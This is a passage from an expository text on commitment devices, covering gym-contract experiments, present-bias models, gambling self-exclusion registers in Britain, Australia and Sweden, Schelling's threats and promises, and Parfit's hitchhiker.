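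In Malawi, for every 100 men who had only the deposit contract, about 64 lost $1.38 each, and about 12 took a test they would otherwise have missed. The men therefore lost a little over $7 per additional test, or between two and three days' income for a typical participant. For the other men who visited a clinic, the contract mostly just delayed access to their own money. A man who knew only these averages would be wise to sign if he thought a test was worth more than about five times his deposit, after allowing for the effort and worry.

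It could well be worth that much. Most tests come back negative, but for a man who has HIV, a test can lead to treatment that saves his life and protects his partners. So the men as a group might gain even though most of them lose money. Losing a deposit therefore doesn't prove that signing was a mistake, just as an owner whose house never burns down wasn't necessarily wrong to insure it. The high failure rates are more worrying because people don't seem to expect them.

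The smoking contract probably has a better balance of gains and losses. The clients who failed lost an average of about 277 pesos each, or around $300 in total. Even if only five of the 21 signers who passed at twelve months quit because of the contract, those losses come to $60 for each of the five, which is small compared with the likely benefit to their health. Some of those who failed also said they had spent less on cigarettes while trying to quit.

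These losses were modest partly because smokers decided how much to deposit as they went along. Those who failed made about seven deposits on average, compared with 21 for those who passed, and most had stopped paying in by the halfway point. This limited their losses but also meant that the people who were struggling had the least money at stake.

Making people deposit more might not help. Bai and colleagues simulated a slightly larger deposit for the patients in Punjab and found that it would have increased their losses overall, because too many of them would still have stayed at home.

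## Gym contracts for more visits and for fewer

Economists often treat take-up of a commitment device as proof that people know they have a self-control problem, because a contract that can cost money and never pays anything extra seems to have no other appeal. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *Who Chooses Commitment?* by offering gym members contracts to exercise more and contracts to exercise less.

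The gym was in a large city in the American Midwest and had ties to a private university, though anyone could join. Recruitment ran from October 2015 to March 2016. The published article covers 1,248 members, and an earlier version, *How are Preferences For Commitment Revealed?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019), covers 1,292. Members answered an online questionnaire, and the researchers then tracked their visits for four weeks.

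In one part of the questionnaire, members chose between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8 times in the four weeks. They were also offered this choice for 12 and 16 visits. The condition could only lose them money, but 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit condition went 3.51 more times on average.

### Accepting both contracts

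The same members also chose between $80 outright and $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% took the conditional $80, depending on the visit limit.

A few people might have a good reason to accept a contract for fewer visits, such as someone who exercises compulsively or who goes to the gym to avoid writing a thesis, but they should not be the same people who want to go more. Carrera and colleagues found that about half of the members who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. Someone who wanted to go between 8 and 15 times could sensibly accept both "at least 8" and "fewer than 16". But nobody can meet both "at least 12" and "fewer than 12", and at each of the three thresholds, people who accepted one contract were more likely to accept the other.

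The contracts for fewer visits appealed to more than just people who rarely went and so had little to lose. Members who expected to go far more often than the contract allowed were almost as likely to accept. Carrera and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that members had misread "fewer" as "more". Members were not clicking at random either, since almost nobody chose $0 over $20 when the questionnaire offered that choice.

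### When it pays to be forced

Members who accepted only the contracts for more visits could still have been acting on self-knowledge. The value of such a contract depends on how often an injury, a deadline or a snowstorm will make going to the gym a bad idea.

Suppose a gym visit takes immediate effort c and brings a later benefit b. A member learns c only on the day, and it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In advance, she wants to go whenever c is below b. But she expects present bias to shrink the benefit to β̂b on the day, where β̂ is, as before, the β she expects to have. She therefore expects to go only when c is below β̂b.

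Now suppose a contract forces her to go whatever the cost. If c is between β̂b and b, she would have stayed at home when she should have gone, so the contract gains her b − c. If c is between b and 1, she would have been right to stay at home, and the contract loses her c − b. Adding up the gains over all possible costs gives the area of a triangle whose base and height are both (1 − β̂)b. The losses form a triangle whose base and height are both 1 − b. The contract is therefore worth

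½[((1 − β̂)b)² − (1 − b)²],

which is positive only if (1 − β̂)b is greater than 1 − b.

The 2019 working paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed, as b + (1 − β̂)b ≤ 1. In its own example, b = 0.8 and β̂ = 0.8, so the left-hand side is 0.96 and the printed condition holds, but Carrera and colleagues correctly say that this person would never want a commitment.

In that example, going to the gym is a mistake only 20% of the time, and the cost never exceeds the benefit by more than a quarter. Being forced to go is still worth −0.0072, though it would be worth +0.0088 if β̂ were 0.7. The table shows how much present bias a person has to foresee before they should want to be forced to go.

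| Benefit b | Chance that going is a mistake | Wants to be forced if β̂ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.89 |

The amounts at stake are also tiny. If the benefit of 0.8 corresponds to $10, the person with a β̂ of 0.7 gains 11 cents from being forced to go, so she would turn down a contract that cost 25 cents.

Penalties that leave her some choice are worse for her in this example. With b = 0.8 and β̂ = 0.7, a penalty of about 0.63, payable later, would get her to the gym on even the most difficult day. A penalty of 0.2 would make her go more often, but she would still expect to pay it 30% of the time, and overall she would be 0.036 worse off than with no contract. When the difficulty of going is spread evenly, as it is here, anyone who wants a contract wants one strong enough to make them go every time, but this isn't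 true for every distribution of difficulty.

An even spread between 0 and 1 also leaves out days when going would be far harder than usual, perhaps because she had the flu. If the burden of going were 3 on 5% of days, being forced to go on those days would lose her an average of 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11, more than ten times what she gained in the favourable case.

Carrera and colleagues prove a more general result. Roughly, nobody with standard present bias should want a commitment if two conditions hold. The first is that going would be a mistake at least as often as the person expects to skip a visit she should have made. The second is that on some of the days when going would be a mistake, the cost is more than slightly above the benefit. The result also applies to contracts covering many days, like the ones at the gym.

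### Rare in markets, common in experiments

Laibson had already concluded from his 2015 calculations that the drawbacks of commitment often outweigh the benefits people perceive. Carrera and colleagues quote him as calling demand for commitment a "hothouse flower that survives only under special parameterizations".

This fits what people buy, but it is less obvious how it fits the restrictions they live under at work and at university. In his 2018 lecture, Laibson lists pop quizzes, laptop bans, compulsory attendance, progress reports and intermediate deadlines. He calls these private paternalism, meaning that a private institution restricts people for their own good. Universities advertise climbing walls and juice bars rather than these restrictions.

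Laibson suggests that people choose an employer or a university by looking at how well earlier workers or students did. An employer whose deadlines make people productive can pay more, and workers come for the pay. They end up with a commitment device without having wanted one or noticed that they needed it. If this is right, low demand for pure commitment devices does not mean that restrictions are useless, because even completely naive people may benefit from the ones that come with a job.

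In experiments, by contrast, demand for commitment devices is high. Across the 31 studies that Carrera and colleagues counted in 2019, an average of 35% of participants accepted penalties they could have avoided, and 46% accepted restrictions on their choices. The published article covers 33 studies and also describes take-up as high. This needs explaining, because theory suggests people should refuse these devices, and hardly anyone buys them outside experiments.

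### How mistakes can look like self-knowledge

One explanation is that people find these contracts hard to value. To judge the 12-visit contract, a member has to estimate how often she will go with and without it, how likely she is to fall short, and how much the extra visits are worth to her. Carrera and colleagues call the resulting errors noisy valuation.

Such errors can produce high take-up even if they average out to zero. Suppose a contract is worth −$10 to each of 100 people, and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −$20 and +$20. About 25 people will overestimate the contract's value by enough to sign, although nobody should. People who underestimate it don't offset this, because they would have declined anyway. If the contract were worth +$10 to everyone, the same errors would reduce take-up from 100 to about 75. Random errors therefore increase take-up when few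 people should want a contract and reduce it when most people should.

The other explanation is that some people like to say yes. They may feel some pressure to accept, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer them something bad. Economists call such influences experimenter demand effects. A general willingness to accept unfamiliar offers fits the members' choices better than an attempt to guess what the researchers wanted, because no such guess would lead someone to promise both more exercise and less.

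Either explanation can account for the overlap between the two contracts. If half of the members valued contracts accurately and declined them all, while the other half accepted each one with a probability of 60% regardless of what it required, 30% of all members would accept any given contract. But 60% of those who accepted a contract for more visits would also accept one for fewer.

Subtracting the 27% to 34% from the take-up of contracts for more visits does not give the real demand for them, because the number of people who accept by mistake depends on how bad the contract is for them. A member who normally goes 14 times a month risks almost nothing by promising to go 8 times, so even a slight inclination to say yes is enough. Carrera and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why the data-entry workers in Mysore mostly chose targets they would have reached anyway.

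Noise of this kind probably isn't limited to gyms. Carrera and colleagues report that in a menu experiment Toussaert published in 2019, only a third of participants made choices fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control. Yet only 17 of the 33 studies of take-up mention confusion, a wish to please or any similar complication.

### Less optimism, less demand

If members accepted contracts because they understood their self-control problem, helping them understand it better should have raised take-up. Carrera and colleagues tried to improve this understanding in a random half of the members before they made their choices.

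In the first of three rounds of recruitment, these members saw a graph of their own visits over the previous 20 weeks, which did not change how often they expected to go. Those in the later rounds also had to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and they learned that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. This made members noticeably less optimistic and reduced take-up of contracts for more visits by an average of 7 percentage points in the 2019 analysis (p = 0.02).

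The model of uncertain costs explains why this might happen. With b = 0.8 and a penalty of 0.2 for not going, a person with a β̂ of 0.9 expects the contract to make her 0.022 worse off. A person with a β̂ of 0.7 expects to be 0.036 worse off, because she thinks she will pay the penalty more often. Neither should sign, but the second person, who knows herself better, would have to make a bigger mistake to do so.

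Similarly, John's savers on Mindanao who reported more temptation were less likely to accept binding instalments. But John measured an existing difference between people, who may also have differed in other ways. The gym researchers created the difference at random, so their result is much stronger evidence about cause and effect.

The information may also have corrected members' beliefs about things other than self-control. Someone who forgets how often she travels for work will overestimate how often she will go to the gym, and the graph would help her too. To test whether members became more aware of their present bias in particular, Carrera and colleagues needed a measure of this awareness that did not depend on whether members accepted a commitment.

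### How much members would pay to change their behaviour

The measure uses ordinary rewards of up to $12 per gym visit. Members forecast how often they would go at each rate. They also stated how much each reward scheme was worth to them, in a procedure designed to make it in their interest to answer truthfully.

Suppose a member expects to go 8 times at the current payment per visit, and 8.67 times if the payment rises by $1. If she has no wish to change her behaviour, the rise is worth about $8.33 to her, which is $1 times the average of the two forecasts. She gains the full dollar on each of the 8 visits she would have made anyway, but only part of a dollar on each additional visit, because she was close to indifferent about making it.

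A member who thinks she goes too little values the rise more than that, because it will also get her to the gym more often. If she would give up $9.50 for it, about $1.20 of that is for the change in her own behaviour. Carrera and colleagues call this the behaviour change premium. In symbols, if w(p) is what a reward of p per visit is worth to her, a(p) is the number of visits she expects to make at that rate, and Δ is the rise, then

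premium = [w(p + Δ) − w(p)]/Δ − ½[a(p + Δ) + a(p)].

Errors distort this method's results much less. Members can undervalue the rise as easily as overvalue it, so their mistakes tend to cancel out in the average. If a member adds a few dollars to every answer because she likes the researchers, subtracting one answer from another removes the extra dollars. The method would still fail if people erred mostly in one direction, or if their wish to please grew with the size of the reward. Risk aversion would make the premium look too small, but more risk-averse members did not value the rewards differently.

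On average, members valued getting themselves to the gym at $1.78 per extra visit, so they wanted to change their behaviour and knew that they might not manage it unaided. The information that reduced take-up of the contracts increased this value, which suggests that members became more aware of their present bias and not just better informed about their schedules.

Carrera and colleagues estimate from the same data an average β of 0.55 and an average β̂ of 0.84, so members foresaw only about a third of their present bias. The information lowered β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78. Under the condition above, a person with a β̂ of 0.84 should want to be forced to go only if there is less than about a 14% chance that going is a mistake, and few gym members can be that sure about the next month.

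The members who most needed the contracts for more visits were not especially likely to accept them. Acceptance was only weakly related to a member's estimated β, her β̂ or her behaviour change premium.

### What the contracts cost the people who chose them

On average, the contracts left the members who chose them worse off, by an estimated $7.91 per person for the 8-visit contract, $18.69 for 12 visits and $10.51 for 16. These losses appear even from the long-run perspective, which judges the contracts by what members wanted when they signed.

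A rough calculation shows how a contract can increase exercise and still be a bad deal. Carrera and colleagues estimate the long-run benefit of a visit at $9.66. With a β of 0.55, a member already goes whenever the effort costs her less than about $5.30. Any visit the contract adds therefore costs her more than that, and leaves her at most about $4.40 better off. At that rate, 3.51 extra visits are worth no more than about $15, and a one-in-five chance of losing $80 is enough to cancel the gain. (The 3.51 is an average for members who got the condition at random, so it may be too high or too low for those who chose it.)

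Somebody else keeps the $80 that a member forfeits, so it is not a loss to society. Excluding such transfers, Carrera and colleagues find that the contracts produce a modest overall gain. Paying everyone a small reward for each visit, set to raise attendance by the same amount, produces a much larger gain. This is because a member who has gone three times by the start of the last week can no longer reach 12 visits, so the contract gives her no reason to go again, whereas a reward per visit still does. The reward also lets her stay at home when she has the flu without losing $80.

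These estimates depend on a particular model of present bias, although Carrera and colleagues checked it against data they had not used to fit it. Brodeur (2024) reran their analysis and confirmed all the main results. This shows that the calculations are sound, but not that the results would hold at another gym.

### Which earlier results survive

The gym members made a single set of choices about contracts they had probably never seen before. Participants in many other commitment experiments did the same, including the smokers approached on the street on Mindanao and the people offered deposit contracts in Malawi. In those cases, take-up alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Evidence that a contract changed behaviour doesn't establish self-knowledge either, because someone who signs by mistake still has a reason to earn back the money at stake.

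Results from people who chose repeatedly, such as the data-entry workers in Mysore and the rickshaw drivers in Chennai, are more reliable. Carrera and colleagues attribute the early choices in Mysore partly to error, because present bias was linked to setting targets only after workers had gained experience.

Comparisons across studies are inconclusive. Carrera and colleagues note that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found more demand for commitment among people with more present bias, while Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019) found less. They recommend that future experiments also offer some contracts that commit people to the opposite of the usual goal. For example, a bank testing a locked savings account could also offer a contract that penalizes customers for saving too much. If many customers accepted it, the bank would have reason to doubt that those who chose the lock did so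 because they knew themselves well.

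## Gambling self-exclusion registers

A gambling self-exclusion register is a list of people who have asked gambling companies to refuse their bets. The national registers in Britain and Australia are a useful comparison for the gym contracts because people neither pay nor are paid to join, and there is no researcher they might want to please.

### How a register works

Gamstop is Britain's self-exclusion register for online gambling. Applicants give their name, date of birth and home address, along with any other addresses, email addresses and mobile numbers they have used with gambling companies. They prove their identity by answering questions about themselves or by sending a photo that software compares with an identity document. Gamstop shares the applicants' details with the companies, which check them against their customer records, and the block usually starts within 24 hours. Since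 March 2020, companies have had to take part to hold a British licence for online gambling.

BetStop, which the Australian government launched in August 2023, covers nearly 200 companies that take bets online or by phone, mostly on sport and racing. *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) found that over half of registrations took less than five minutes. Once someone has joined, the companies must refuse their bets, close their accounts, pay out any balance and stop sending them marketing.

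| | Gamstop | BetStop |
|---|---|---|
| Terms on offer | Six months, one year or five years | Three months to a lifetime |
| Leaving early | Impossible | Possible after three months, or at any time for people who have registered before |
| Steps for leaving | After the term ends, a phone call and a 24-hour wait | To leave early, a talk with a doctor, psychologist or counsellor, a signed declaration and a seven-day wait |
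| When the term ends | The exclusion continues for up to seven years unless the person phones to end it | The exclusion ends automatically, with an email reminder two weeks before |

People who join BetStop can name up to five supporters, who receive a message if the person applies to leave early or when their exclusion is about to end. Only about one in ten active users has named a supporter.

Companies can only block people they recognise. Eccles cites an Australian news report about a person on BetStop who opened an account with a different first name, email address and phone number, then lost over $70,000. Some companies also told him that people deliberately register with details that don't match their betting accounts, so that they can keep any winnings but demand their losses back on the grounds that the company should have blocked them. The more often companies check BetStop, the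 more they pay for it, though those that check too little risk a fine.

BetStop does not cover betting shops, pubs or casinos. Most Australian states have separate schemes for these, and gamblers may have to join them venue by venue. One person interviewed for ACMA's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025) expected to feel ashamed walking into every local venue to ask for a ban. (ACMA is the Australian Communications and Media Authority, the regulator responsible for BetStop.)

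Shame may also make a venue ban more effective, because a gambler who goes back risks being recognised, whereas nobody sees an attempt to gamble by phone at home. Håkansson and Komzia (2023) raise this possibility in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, a study of Spelpaus, the Swedish national register. Spelpaus covers online companies and physical venues such as casinos, but not lottery tickets sold in shops. People can exclude themselves for one, three, six or twelve months, and can follow one term with another.

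### How many people have joined

ACMA's *BetStop* statistics show that 65,430 people had registered by 30 June 2026, of whom 40,160 were still excluded. Thirty-eight percent had chosen a lifetime exclusion and 18% the three-month minimum. *Australia's BetStop Self-Exclusion Register Surpasses 67,000 Registrations In Third Year Of Operation* (Prior, 2026) reports that the total a month later was 67,480, with 41,290 still excluded.

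Gamstop is much larger. Registrations rose by 16% in the first half of 2026 and the total reached 614,738, according to newsnet5's *Rise in GamStop Registrations in H1 2026 Highlights Growing Gambling Awareness* (2026). That total includes people who have since left. At the end of 2024, 466,726 of the 532,484 people who had ever joined were still excluded, according to Focus Gaming News' *Gamstop surpasses half a million UK registrations*.

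About 88% of the people who had joined Gamstop were still excluded, compared with 61% for BetStop, probably partly because Gamstop exclusions continue until the person phones to end them. About 433,000 people joined before 2024. If 55% of them chose a term of six months or a year, as users do overall, about 238,000 had reached the end of a term by the end of 2024. But only about 66,000 people had left. Most of the others had either renewed or never phoned, so someone who counts as excluded in Britain may have completed their chosen term years ago.

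Both registers are small compared with the number of people who have gambling problems. Researchers usually measure these problems with the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question test scored from 0 to 27, where 8 or more indicates a serious problem. The Australian Institute of Family Studies report *Understanding public awareness of BetStop in Australia* puts about 400,000 Australian bettors in this range. BetStop's active users equal about 10% of that number, but only 55% of the users in ACMA's survey scored 8 or more, so the share of these bettors who are registered would be under 6%.

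Clarke (2025) reported that 2.7% of adults in Britain scored 8 or more in 2024. That is roughly 1.4 million people, about three times the number on Gamstop at the time. These comparisons slightly understate what the registers achieve, because people who stop gambling after joining may no longer score 8 or more.

In a 2024 AIFS survey of 3,881 Australian adults, only 26.5% knew about BetStop, as did 33.5% of those who had bet in the past year. Low registration is therefore weak evidence that gamblers don't want to be excluded.

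### Gambling while excluded

In 2022, Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 Swedes, of whom 135 had used Spelpaus. Forty-nine percent of those users had gambled while excluded. The true figure is probably lower, because the survey was open only to people who had gambled in the past year and so left out Spelpaus users who had not. The survey also counted buying a single lottery ticket from a grocery shop as gambling, although Spelpaus does not cover such purchases.

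A similar survey in 2020 found that 38% of Spelpaus users had gambled while excluded. Håkansson and Komzia suggest that the problem may have grown, but the earlier survey had only about 70 Spelpaus users, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The share would also tend to rise over time, because both surveys counted anyone who had *ever* gambled while excluded.

The research company Ipsos surveyed more than 4,600 Gamstop users in 2024. Three out of four no longer gambled online and 48% no longer gambled at all, according to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*. Only 8% said they had used unlicensed sites. Gamstop contrasts this with a Deal Me Out study of 100 people who had experience of addiction and had used such sites, 67% of whom did so to get around Gamstop.

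The two figures are compatible because one is a share of Gamstop users and the other is a share of people already using unlicensed sites. The 8% may well be too low, because people who have got around a register have little reason to tell the organisation that runs it. SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025) describes how some unlicensed sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos".

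ACMA's survey is the most detailed of the three but has the lowest response rate. The researchers invited 12,876 current and former BetStop users who had agreed to take part in research, and 381 (3%) responded. Among those who had previously bet online or by phone on sport or racing, 81% had stopped completely while on the register and 15% had cut down. Seventy-eight percent of all respondents said their quality of life had improved.

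Some people moved to other kinds of gambling. Of those who already bet in person, 25% did more of it after joining, though 63% did less or stopped. In interviews, most people who had increased another kind of gambling said they were still better off, because getting to a betting shop with cash took more effort than opening an app.

Registers may work less well for people with the most serious difficulties. At a Swedish clinic for gambling disorder, patients who gambled while excluded were more likely to have other psychiatric conditions than those who didn't, according to *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*. They most commonly got around the exclusion by using unlicensed sites.

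Little is known about what happens after people leave the register. In ACMA's survey, 58% of former users had gone back to betting online or by phone on sport or racing after not doing so while excluded. Only about 26 people answered the question, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, even if those who replied were typical. Most of them said they were spending less than before they joined. BetStop's records are better evidence that some people struggle. Eccles reports that over 5,800 people had registered again after completing a first exclusion, when about 19,000 were off the register.

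### What would have happened anyway

None of these studies assigned people to a register at random. People often join at an unusually bad time, when their gambling is likely to fall anyway, so a fall after joining may not be due to the register.

Suppose a man loses $2,000 in one month out of ten, at random, and $200 in each of the others. He joins a register after one of the $2,000 months and stops gambling. Without the register, he would have lost an average of 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 2,000 = $380 the following month, so joining saved him $380 on average. Comparing his losses in the month before he joined with those in the month after would overstate the saving as $2,000.

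People who join have usually decided to change, and 53% of those in ACMA's survey used other support while on the register, such as a counsellor or their family. Some of the improvement must be due to that decision and support. The register makes licensed betting harder, but the surveys can't show how much it reduces people's total losses.

Researchers could run a randomised study without denying anyone access to the register. Betting companies could send some customers, chosen at random, a personal invitation to join, and researchers could then compare the bank records of everyone invited with those of everyone not invited. Two thirds of Australian bettors had not heard of BetStop in 2024, so an invitation could greatly increase how many join.

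### Demand without an experiment

Registers are an important exception to the low demand for commitment devices outside experiments. People have to look for them and prove their identity, so few probably join just to be agreeable. Thousands have renewed or rejoined after trying one, so their choice is less likely to be a simple mistake.

Some people join for reasons other than self-control. Thirteen percent of the people in ACMA's survey had not bet online or by phone in the year before they registered, and many of them wanted to stop betting companies from sending them marketing. A couple of people told interviewers they had joined while applying for a mortgage, partly so the bank wouldn't see gambling on their statements. Others joined under pressure from their families.

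Registers are free, so sign-ups don't measure how much money people would pay to be excluded. People who join give up all the legal gambling the register covers for as long as the exclusion lasts. This is a very small loss for someone who is sure they want to stop, but a larger one for someone who would like to keep betting $10 on the football every Saturday, because a register cannot allow that bet and block the others. In ACMA's survey, 48% had joined to stop completely and 45% to cut down (people could give both reasons). When asked what had made joining difficult, 20% said they still wanted to gamble socially and 17% said they didn't want to stop completely.

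This may explain why registers attract more people than most commitment devices sold to the public. In the gym example, a commitment was worthwhile only if the person would rarely have a good reason to break it. A compulsive gambler may be much surer of that than a gym member. Gambling losses can also be far larger than those from missing a few gym visits.

### A decision made after a bad night

People often join a gambling register when they are upset, whereas Ulysses was calm when he asked his crew to tie him up. Several of ACMA's interviewees had signed up just after losing a lot of money, and one described being so angry with themselves that they decided immediately. In the survey, 38% joined as soon as they heard about BetStop.

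A heavy loss might make someone see clearly how gambling is harming them, or it might lead them to agree to a ban they will later find excessive. One former BetStop user, who had been through rehabilitation, resented that companies still refused to reopen an account after the exclusion ended. A register that people can join in five minutes will include some who would have chosen differently a week later.

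A waiting period before joining would exclude fewer people by mistake, but it would also lose many who need help, since interviewees described feeling ready to act only rarely and briefly. A short first term avoids this problem because people can join immediately and reconsider after three months. Over 4,000 people have extended a BetStop exclusion, a third of them for life.

### How hard it should be to leave

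Groups working to reduce gambling harm told Eccles that leaving BetStop early is too easy, especially now that people can sign the declaration online. He recommended that the government consider requiring stronger evidence that the person has seen a professional. He also recommended applying the three-month minimum to people who have registered before, because repeatedly joining and leaving can be a sign of harm.

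A lifetime exclusion on BetStop can currently end after little more than three months, whereas nobody can end Gamstop's five-year term early. Gamstop users can also have the term renew automatically up to four times. They can turn renewal off only in the last six months of each term, and if they don't, they are excluded for another five years.

The β model suggests why a waiting period can be useful even if people are free to leave the register. Suppose an evening's gambling brings immediate enjoyment worth 6 and later costs of 8, and that a man's β is 0.5. Gambling tonight would be worth 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 to him, so he would do it if he could. If he has to wait a week, he discounts the enjoyment as well as the costs, so the same evening is worth 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 and he doesn't apply to leave. A man whose enjoyment was worth 10 would still apply, because the evening would be worth 0.5 × (10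 − 8) = 1 to him.

The wait helps much less when someone underestimates how much they will gamble afterwards. A man who expects to place only small bets may be happy to wait seven days, and nothing will stop him from placing larger ones once he has left the register. The compulsory talk with a professional may help him more, if the professional knows his history.

Only about 2% of BetStop users have left the register early, though the company that runs it told Eccles that this was more than it expected. The company also said that people with longer exclusions were more likely to cancel. ACMA's survey found the reverse, with 16% of people whose terms were under a year cancelling and none of those with lifetime exclusions. The company's records are more reliable on this point because the survey reached only 41 people who had left the register for any reason.

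Some users want leaving to be difficult. ACMA's interviewees thought an easy process would tempt them to cancel when they felt an urge to gamble, and the few who had tried to leave were glad they hadn't succeeded. Most interviewees were still on the register, so their views are weak evidence about people who left. Ipsos suggested that Gamstop could offer longer or lifetime exclusions for people who want to stop for good, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK Gamstop self-exclusion scheme*. Ipsos also found that users with five-year terms were more likely to have stopped gambling, but people who choose five years are probably more determined to stop in the first place.

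Others, mainly from the betting industry, wanted BetStop to offer only permanent, irrevocable exclusions, partly because short ones create a lot of administrative work. Eccles rejected this because it might discourage people from joining. ACMA's survey supports him. Among 148 people who had chosen exclusions shorter than a lifetime, 42% said they didn't want to give up gambling forever and 37% just wanted to try stopping. Like the Ugandan pupils who saved more when their accounts had looser rules, some gamblers may accept a restriction only if it is fairly mild.

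How an exclusion ends may matter as much as how long it lasts. BetStop's reminder gives people a chance to renew, but one former user told ACMA's interviewers that they had stopped thinking about gambling until the email arrived, then waited for the exclusion to end and started betting again that day. Betting companies can also resume their marketing, and one emailed promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their exclusions ended. Eccles recommended banning such marketing unless the customer asks for it, but saw no need to change the reminders because so many people extend their exclusions after receiving one.

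Gamstop sends no reminder, and people who do nothing remain excluded, so those who have lost interest in gambling don't have to think about it. People who want to gamble again can phone Gamstop.

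## Binding oneself to change what others do

People join a gambling register because they expect to want to bet later. A firm whose managers always carry out their plans can also gain by giving up an option, if a competitor sees it do so.

Suppose one firm has a market to itself and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can share the market or fight by cutting its prices until both firms lose money.

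| | Incumbent gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 3 | 0 |
| Rival enters, incumbent shares | 1 | 1 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

The incumbent can announce that it will fight, but the rival has no reason to believe it, because once the rival is in the market, the incumbent gets 2 more by sharing than by fighting. The rival therefore enters, and each firm gets 1.

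Now suppose the incumbent can no longer share, because it has signed contracts with its customers that oblige it to undercut any newcomer. The rival would get −1 by entering, so it stays out, and the incumbent gets 3 without having to fight. That is 2 more than it would get by sharing, so it would pay up to 2 to lose the option to share.

### Threats and burned bridges

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, would call the incumbent's position a threat. He uses the word only when people say they will respond to an action in a way they would rather not when the time comes. A landowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving a warning, because she would want to call them anyway. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat, because she would rather not shoot him even if he stayed.

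To make a threat believable, a person has to change what they will want to do later. Schelling describes this as visibly and irreversibly lowering some of one's own payoffs. The incumbent could do this without making sharing impossible, by agreeing to pay a penalty of more than 2 if it shares. With a penalty of only 1.5, sharing would be worth −0.5, which is still better than the −1 from fighting, so the rival would enter and the incumbent would share and pay the penalty. The incumbent would then be worse off than if it had never bound itself, like the savers on Mindanao whose penalties were too small to keep them saving.

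An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy that hoped to drive it back now faces a fight to the end and may withdraw. A heavy fine for paying blackmail can protect potential victims, because a blackmailer has little to gain from threatening people who can't afford to pay, though Schelling notes that the blackmailer might get round this by offering to pay the fine. He also repeats an unofficial report that when the US Treasury froze Communist Chinese assets during the Korean War, it deliberately froze some belonging to non-Communists, so that nobody could extort money from them by threatening their relatives in China. These owners gained from losing access to their money, much like savers who lock up money to avoid requests from their families.

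Schelling disagreed with some game theorists who had held that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the victim more than the person making it. His 1956 essay gives the example of a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. The threat can work if the other driver believes it, because then nobody has to carry it out. The harm to the person making the threat matters when the threat might fail, which is nearly always possible in practice.

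### Promises and hostages

*Credible commitments* points out that a threat burdens the person who made it when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. Someone whose promise works has to deliver after getting what they wanted, so other people want some assurance that they will.

Schelling's example is a corporation's right to be sued. A company that couldn't be sued for breaking its contracts would struggle to borrow money or find business partners. Schelling also considers a kidnapper who might like to let his victim go, but the victim can't convincingly promise not to identify him. He suggests that the victim could confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or even do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other.

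Hostages serve the same purpose. Schelling imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in the Soviet Union, which would make an American nuclear attack on Russia almost unthinkable. He then observed that the children could stay at home, because if both countries agreed not to defend their populations against attack, each would have the other's children at its mercy anyway.

A hostage is only useful if the other side knows how much the giver cares about the hostage. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he cares about her.

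Some situations require both a threat and a promise. Schelling describes twenty men held up by a robber with six bullets. They could overpower him if they were willing to lose six men, and they might not lose anyone if they could commit themselves to rushing him unless he surrendered. But he has no reason to surrender if he expects them to kill him once he gives up his gun, so they also have to commit themselves to sparing his life.

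### The stranded traveller

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known philosophical example of a promise that cannot be believed. A man's car breaks down in the desert. He offers the only other driver a large reward to take him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He knows that he never does what will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. He can't lie convincingly, so the driver knows this too and leaves him in the desert.

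*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives dollar values for a similar case. The lift is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach the city. If the traveller could give up the option of refusing to pay, she would get the lift and gain $999,000, so she should be willing to pay almost that much to lose the option.

*Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. If the driver is right with probability p, a traveller who will pay can expect p × $999,000, while one who won't can expect (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The traveller who will pay does better if p is above about 50.03%.

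An ordinary traveller could bind herself by signing an enforceable contract, or by giving the driver a watch that she would pay more than $1,000 to get back. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she doesn't need a device if she is the sort of person who will pay. In their theory, rational people do what they would have bound themselves to do (philosophers call a related idea resolute choice). Such a traveller gains nothing by giving up the option to refuse, because she wasn't going to use it.

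Under causal decision theory, the main alternative, people should consider only what their action will bring about. At the cash machine, the traveller is already safe, and paying can't change whether the driver stopped for her, so by this theory she should keep the money. Under functional decision theory, she should treat her way of deciding as something that affects both her action and the driver's prediction. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that the driver's prediction depends on how the traveller decides, so the two are correlated even if the driver decides in a completely different way.

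The obvious objection is that she is paying $1,000 for something she already has. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with another puzzle. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one glass box, and puts $1,000,000 in another only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind. The player can see that both boxes are full. Some philosophers would take both boxes but pay the driver, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people want to pay the driver because refusing would cheat someone who had saved their life.

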